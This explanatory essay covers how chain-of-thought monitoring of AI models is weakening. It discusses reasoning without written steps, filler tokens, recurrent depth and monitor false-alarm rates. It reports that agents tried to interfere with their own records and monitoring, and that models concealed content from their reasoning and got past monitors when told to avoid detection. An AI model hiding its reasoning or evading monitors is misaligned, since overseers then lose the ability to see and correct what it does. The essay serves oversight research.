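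The first condition has weakened fastest. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) described pre-release tests of new models. One test measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working, with difficulty measured as the time a strong competition student would need. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take such a student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). No model AISI had tested before had solved problems that take longer than about 6 minutes.

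A separate group of researchers found it harder to give a single number. For *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, where "no-CoT" means "without chain of thought", they ran Astra on 37 benchmarks covering mathematics, puzzles, programming and other skills. These are some of the scores without written reasoning, in percent:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63 | 100 |
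| Competition programming | 54 | 79 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract visual puzzles | 1 | 55 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3 | 15 |

The researchers estimated Astra's time horizon without written steps, meaning the length of task it completes half the time. The best fit on the 31 benchmarks with very short answers put this at 2.5 hours, and put the 80% horizon at one minute. Astra was nearly perfect on ten of these benchmarks but did badly on some that people finish in minutes, so its success rate hardly depended on task length. As a result, a small change in the data moves the 50% horizon a long way.

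To steady the estimate, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. That lowered the horizon to 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks on which Astra scored close to the maximum gave an estimate of 9 minutes. They concluded that the horizon was between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

One commenter objected that nobody knows whether Astra would fail every longer task, and concluded only that its horizon, if it has a meaningful one, is probably above 8 minutes. That seems the safer reading, but the change is still fast. The same researchers' median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was more than 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade, and Astra came out that September.

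### The link to better pretraining

Much of this ability seems to come from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure progress there by perplexity. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next at position $i$, then over $N$ tokens

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A lower perplexity means the model predicts text better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

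*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), a November study from OpenAI, found that lower perplexity and some changes in architecture improve reasoning without written steps. Lower perplexity probably helps because ordinary text often gives a result without the working behind it, like the answers at the back of a textbook. A model can predict such a result well only if it works it out within its layers.

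This is awkward for overseers because pretraining aims to lower perplexity. Developers can hardly choose to stop improving a model's predictions, even if they choose not to grade its reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more capable, although they call their measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the blogger draganover collects further evidence for the link and urges every leading developer to publish how its models' perplexity relates to their horizons without written steps.

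Readers of the Astra estimate disagreed about how much a horizon of 15 or 40 minutes matters. One pointed out that a person can form a bad intention in four minutes, and that an agent on a long job could do so repeatedly. Another replied that even an hour is too little for long-term planning or for getting past well-designed monitors.

In a standard transformer, the limited number of layers supports the second view. Reasoning the model doesn't write down at different points in a run can't build on itself for long, because each chain of steps ends at the top layer. A plan that takes days therefore has to leave some trace in the text or in the agent's files, but that trace may be brief, and a monitor would have to recognize it.

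### Whether the text matches the computation

Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning, the text may show only part of it. Korbak and colleagues suggest testing this by changing the chain of thought and seeing whether the answer changes. The experiments with planted errors did something similar, and the errors often changed the answers of ordinary models, so the text was clearly part of their computation. Strong reasoning models usually recovered from the errors, and much of the correction was visible in the text.

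Text can also help a model without revealing anything about its reasoning. The study that estimated Astra's horizon also tested the effect of adding a row of unrelated counting numbers (1, 2, 3 and so on) to the end of each problem, while still allowing no written reasoning. On competition mathematics, 50 of these numbers raised Astra's score by 6.5 points and 500 raised it by 12.4. The numbers probably help because each extra token gives the model another place to compute in parallel, although it does not lengthen the chain of dependent steps. The effect was much smaller on graduate-level science questions, and on one test of strategic reasoning the added numbers lowered the score.

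So a harmless-looking paragraph could in principle serve the same purpose as the counting numbers, while the reasoning that matters stays in the model's layers. OpenAI looked for a related problem, in which a model hides reasoning in ordinary and seemingly unrelated text, and found no evidence of it (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). The company takes this as a sign that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

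Incidents give some support to this. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents have tried to interfere with their own records and monitoring, but that their reasoning stayed transparent when they did. METR found no evidence that a model had successfully falsified its reasoning. But these cases don't show how often the written reasoning is complete, because people are less likely to notice an incident when the reasoning contains nothing suspicious.

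Developers may be able to train for a closer match. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The usual measure of this is mutual information. For a prompt $x$, a chain of thought $c$ and an output $y$, it is the average of

$$\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x,c)}{p(y\mid x)}$$

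If an output has a probability of 25% given the prompt alone and 90% given both the prompt and the reasoning, the reasoning supplies about 1.8 bits of information about the output. If the output was already 95% likely given the prompt, the reasoning could supply at most about 0.07 bits.

Bakker, Anwar and two colleagues first tried this training on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable. One had learned to compress its reasoning, one had been trained against a monitor, and one had been trained on artificial documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models without this damage, the training made unsafe responses easier to predict from the reasoning and made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

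The method needs neither labels nor a monitor, so it doesn't directly train the model to satisfy a monitor. But the measure is incomplete, because a chain of thought that only stated the answer would predict the output perfectly without showing the reasons for it.

### Control over the reasoning text

A model that knows someone is reading its reasoning could leave things out, but the evidence in March 2026 suggested that models were bad at this. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports on more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing a question from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning. For example, a model might have to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain keywords, or add a given word to every sentence.

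The 13 models that OpenAI tested followed the instruction in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. They usually understood it, and often remarked in their reasoning that they were breaking the rule but continued anyway. Telling them that someone was monitoring the text helped only slightly. An automatic search for better prompts raised compliance on some instructions, but the improvement carried over poorly to new ones.

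Larger models had somewhat more control, and models that reasoned for longer had less. This may be partly because a single slip counts as a failure, and longer reasoning gives a model more chances to slip. If a model has a 95% chance of following an instruction through each 1,000 tokens, it has a 60% chance of following it through 10,000 tokens and an 8% chance through 50,000. Counting a single slip as a failure is right for monitoring, since one revealing sentence may be enough.

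OpenAI was cautious about generalizing from the result. Writing in lowercase and hiding a purpose are different skills, and a model with a purpose to hide might try harder than one only following a user's instruction. The company called the test an early warning and began publishing scores for its new models.

In September, OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In December, AISI also found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving certain content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still have difficulty doing this over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use without being told to.

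The effect of training is less clear than it looked in March. In the March study, reinforcement learning on mathematics cut a small open model's control by more than a factor of ten, but Pachocki and colleagues found in November that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase control. Both findings may be right, because reinforcement learning can train many different skills. Rewarding only correct answers to mathematics problems does not encourage a model to keep to a style, but training on a wide range of instructions might.

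Models also increasingly notice that someone may be reading their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew about a monitor. Reasoning in a test may therefore differ from reasoning in real use, though none of this proves that the models intend to hide anything. In tests where models were told to avoid detection, AISI found that recent models got past a monitor more often than earlier ones, and OpenAI reports that Astra can sometimes do so.

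AISI had warned of this in May. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight* and concluded that the foundations of current oversight were likely to erode without intervention. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties it tracks had weakened, "some faster than we anticipated". Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessor.

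### More evidence, and more to read

Longer chains of thought can help overseers because they have more places where a model's purpose can show, and the model has to control all of them to hide it. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, from December 2025, found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. It also found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could match the performance of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and be easier to monitor, though this required more computing.

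Two of the benchmarks in the Astra estimate suggest how much a monitor gains from reading the reasoning. Astra, acting as the monitor, looked for sabotage in 263 cases, with a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1.5% of the harmless ones. It caught 54% of the sabotage from the actions alone and 99% when it also saw the chain of thought. GPT-5.5 did about equally well. The 99% figure would presumably be lower if the agents in those records had written less or more carefully.

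Even a monitor that accurate gives people many false alarms to review. Suppose one run in 1,000 involves sabotage. Out of 100,000 runs, the monitor would correctly flag 99 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly flag about 1,500 harmless ones, so only about 6% of its alarms would be real. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much work or disruption each alarm causes. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms is still useful if the system can easily have the agent try the step again.

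People could not do the first reading. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem. One person reading day and night would need more than 700 years to get through them, at three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute. So one model reads what another has written, which also costs money. OpenAI now monitors every external use of Astra that involves tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost".

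The monitoring model may also read a long record less reliably than a short one. Splitting the record into pieces would help, but might hide a plan that is visible only across several pieces. No study here measures how well monitors read a run of several million tokens, the length at which agents now work.

Developers also have a financial reason to shorten a model's reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warn that penalizing length could lead a model to skip the steps an overseer most needs to see. A developer that does this to cut its computing bill may not notice that those steps are missing, because the answers can stay just as good.

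### Recurrent depth

A change in architecture could weaken the argument from layers directly. In a standard transformer, each token passes through the stack of layers once. With recurrent depth, a block of layers runs several times on the same token before the model writes anything, and each pass starts from the result of the one before. If $a$ layers come before the block, $b$ layers are in it, $c$ come after it, and the block runs $r$ times, the number of layers in series is

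$$a+rb+c$$

An 80-layer model that runs its middle 40 layers four times has a depth of $20+4\times 40+20=200$, with no additional text. The loop carries a result from a higher layer back to a lower one, which only a written token could do before.

Self-correction could then happen where overseers can't read it. When the agent in the opening example repaired its median function, overseers could read the failed test and the agent's reasoning about it. A model with recurrent depth might arrive at 3 on the first pass, detect the problem with even-length lists on the next, and write only 2.5. Its intermediate results between passes are long lists of numbers. Researchers can study these, but Korbak and colleagues wrote in 2025 that turning the methods for doing so into reliable tools for overseeing agents would take further breakthroughs.

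On 1 September 2026, two days before GPT-6 Astra came out, The Information reported that the model uses this technique, though only to a limited extent. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) collects the reactions. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the research organization Redwood Research, did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, but feared that OpenAI could now greatly increase the recurrence. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt worried that later models would reason almost entirely without text.

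OpenAI disputes The Information's report and denies that Astra's thinking has moved into a hidden layer, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). The company does say that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and that this was unintentional. It has confirmed in its own publications that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at controlling its reasoning text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that monitoring models' thoughts would keep getting harder.

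The November study found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps, but this general result doesn't show whether Astra has such changes. In December, draganover still wrote that Astra is "reportedly" a model of this kind. Measurements of Astra's ability don't settle the question either, because better pretraining would also raise that ability, and the tests don't separate the two causes.

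For an overseer, the cause matters more for later models than for Astra itself. Better pretraining lets a model do more with a fixed number of layers, while recurrence increases the number of layers the model runs. A developer could increase that number again by running the loop more times.

Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki, had asked developers to weigh this kind of decision, measure monitorability, and publish the results with each model. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, this information goes in a report to the AI Office.
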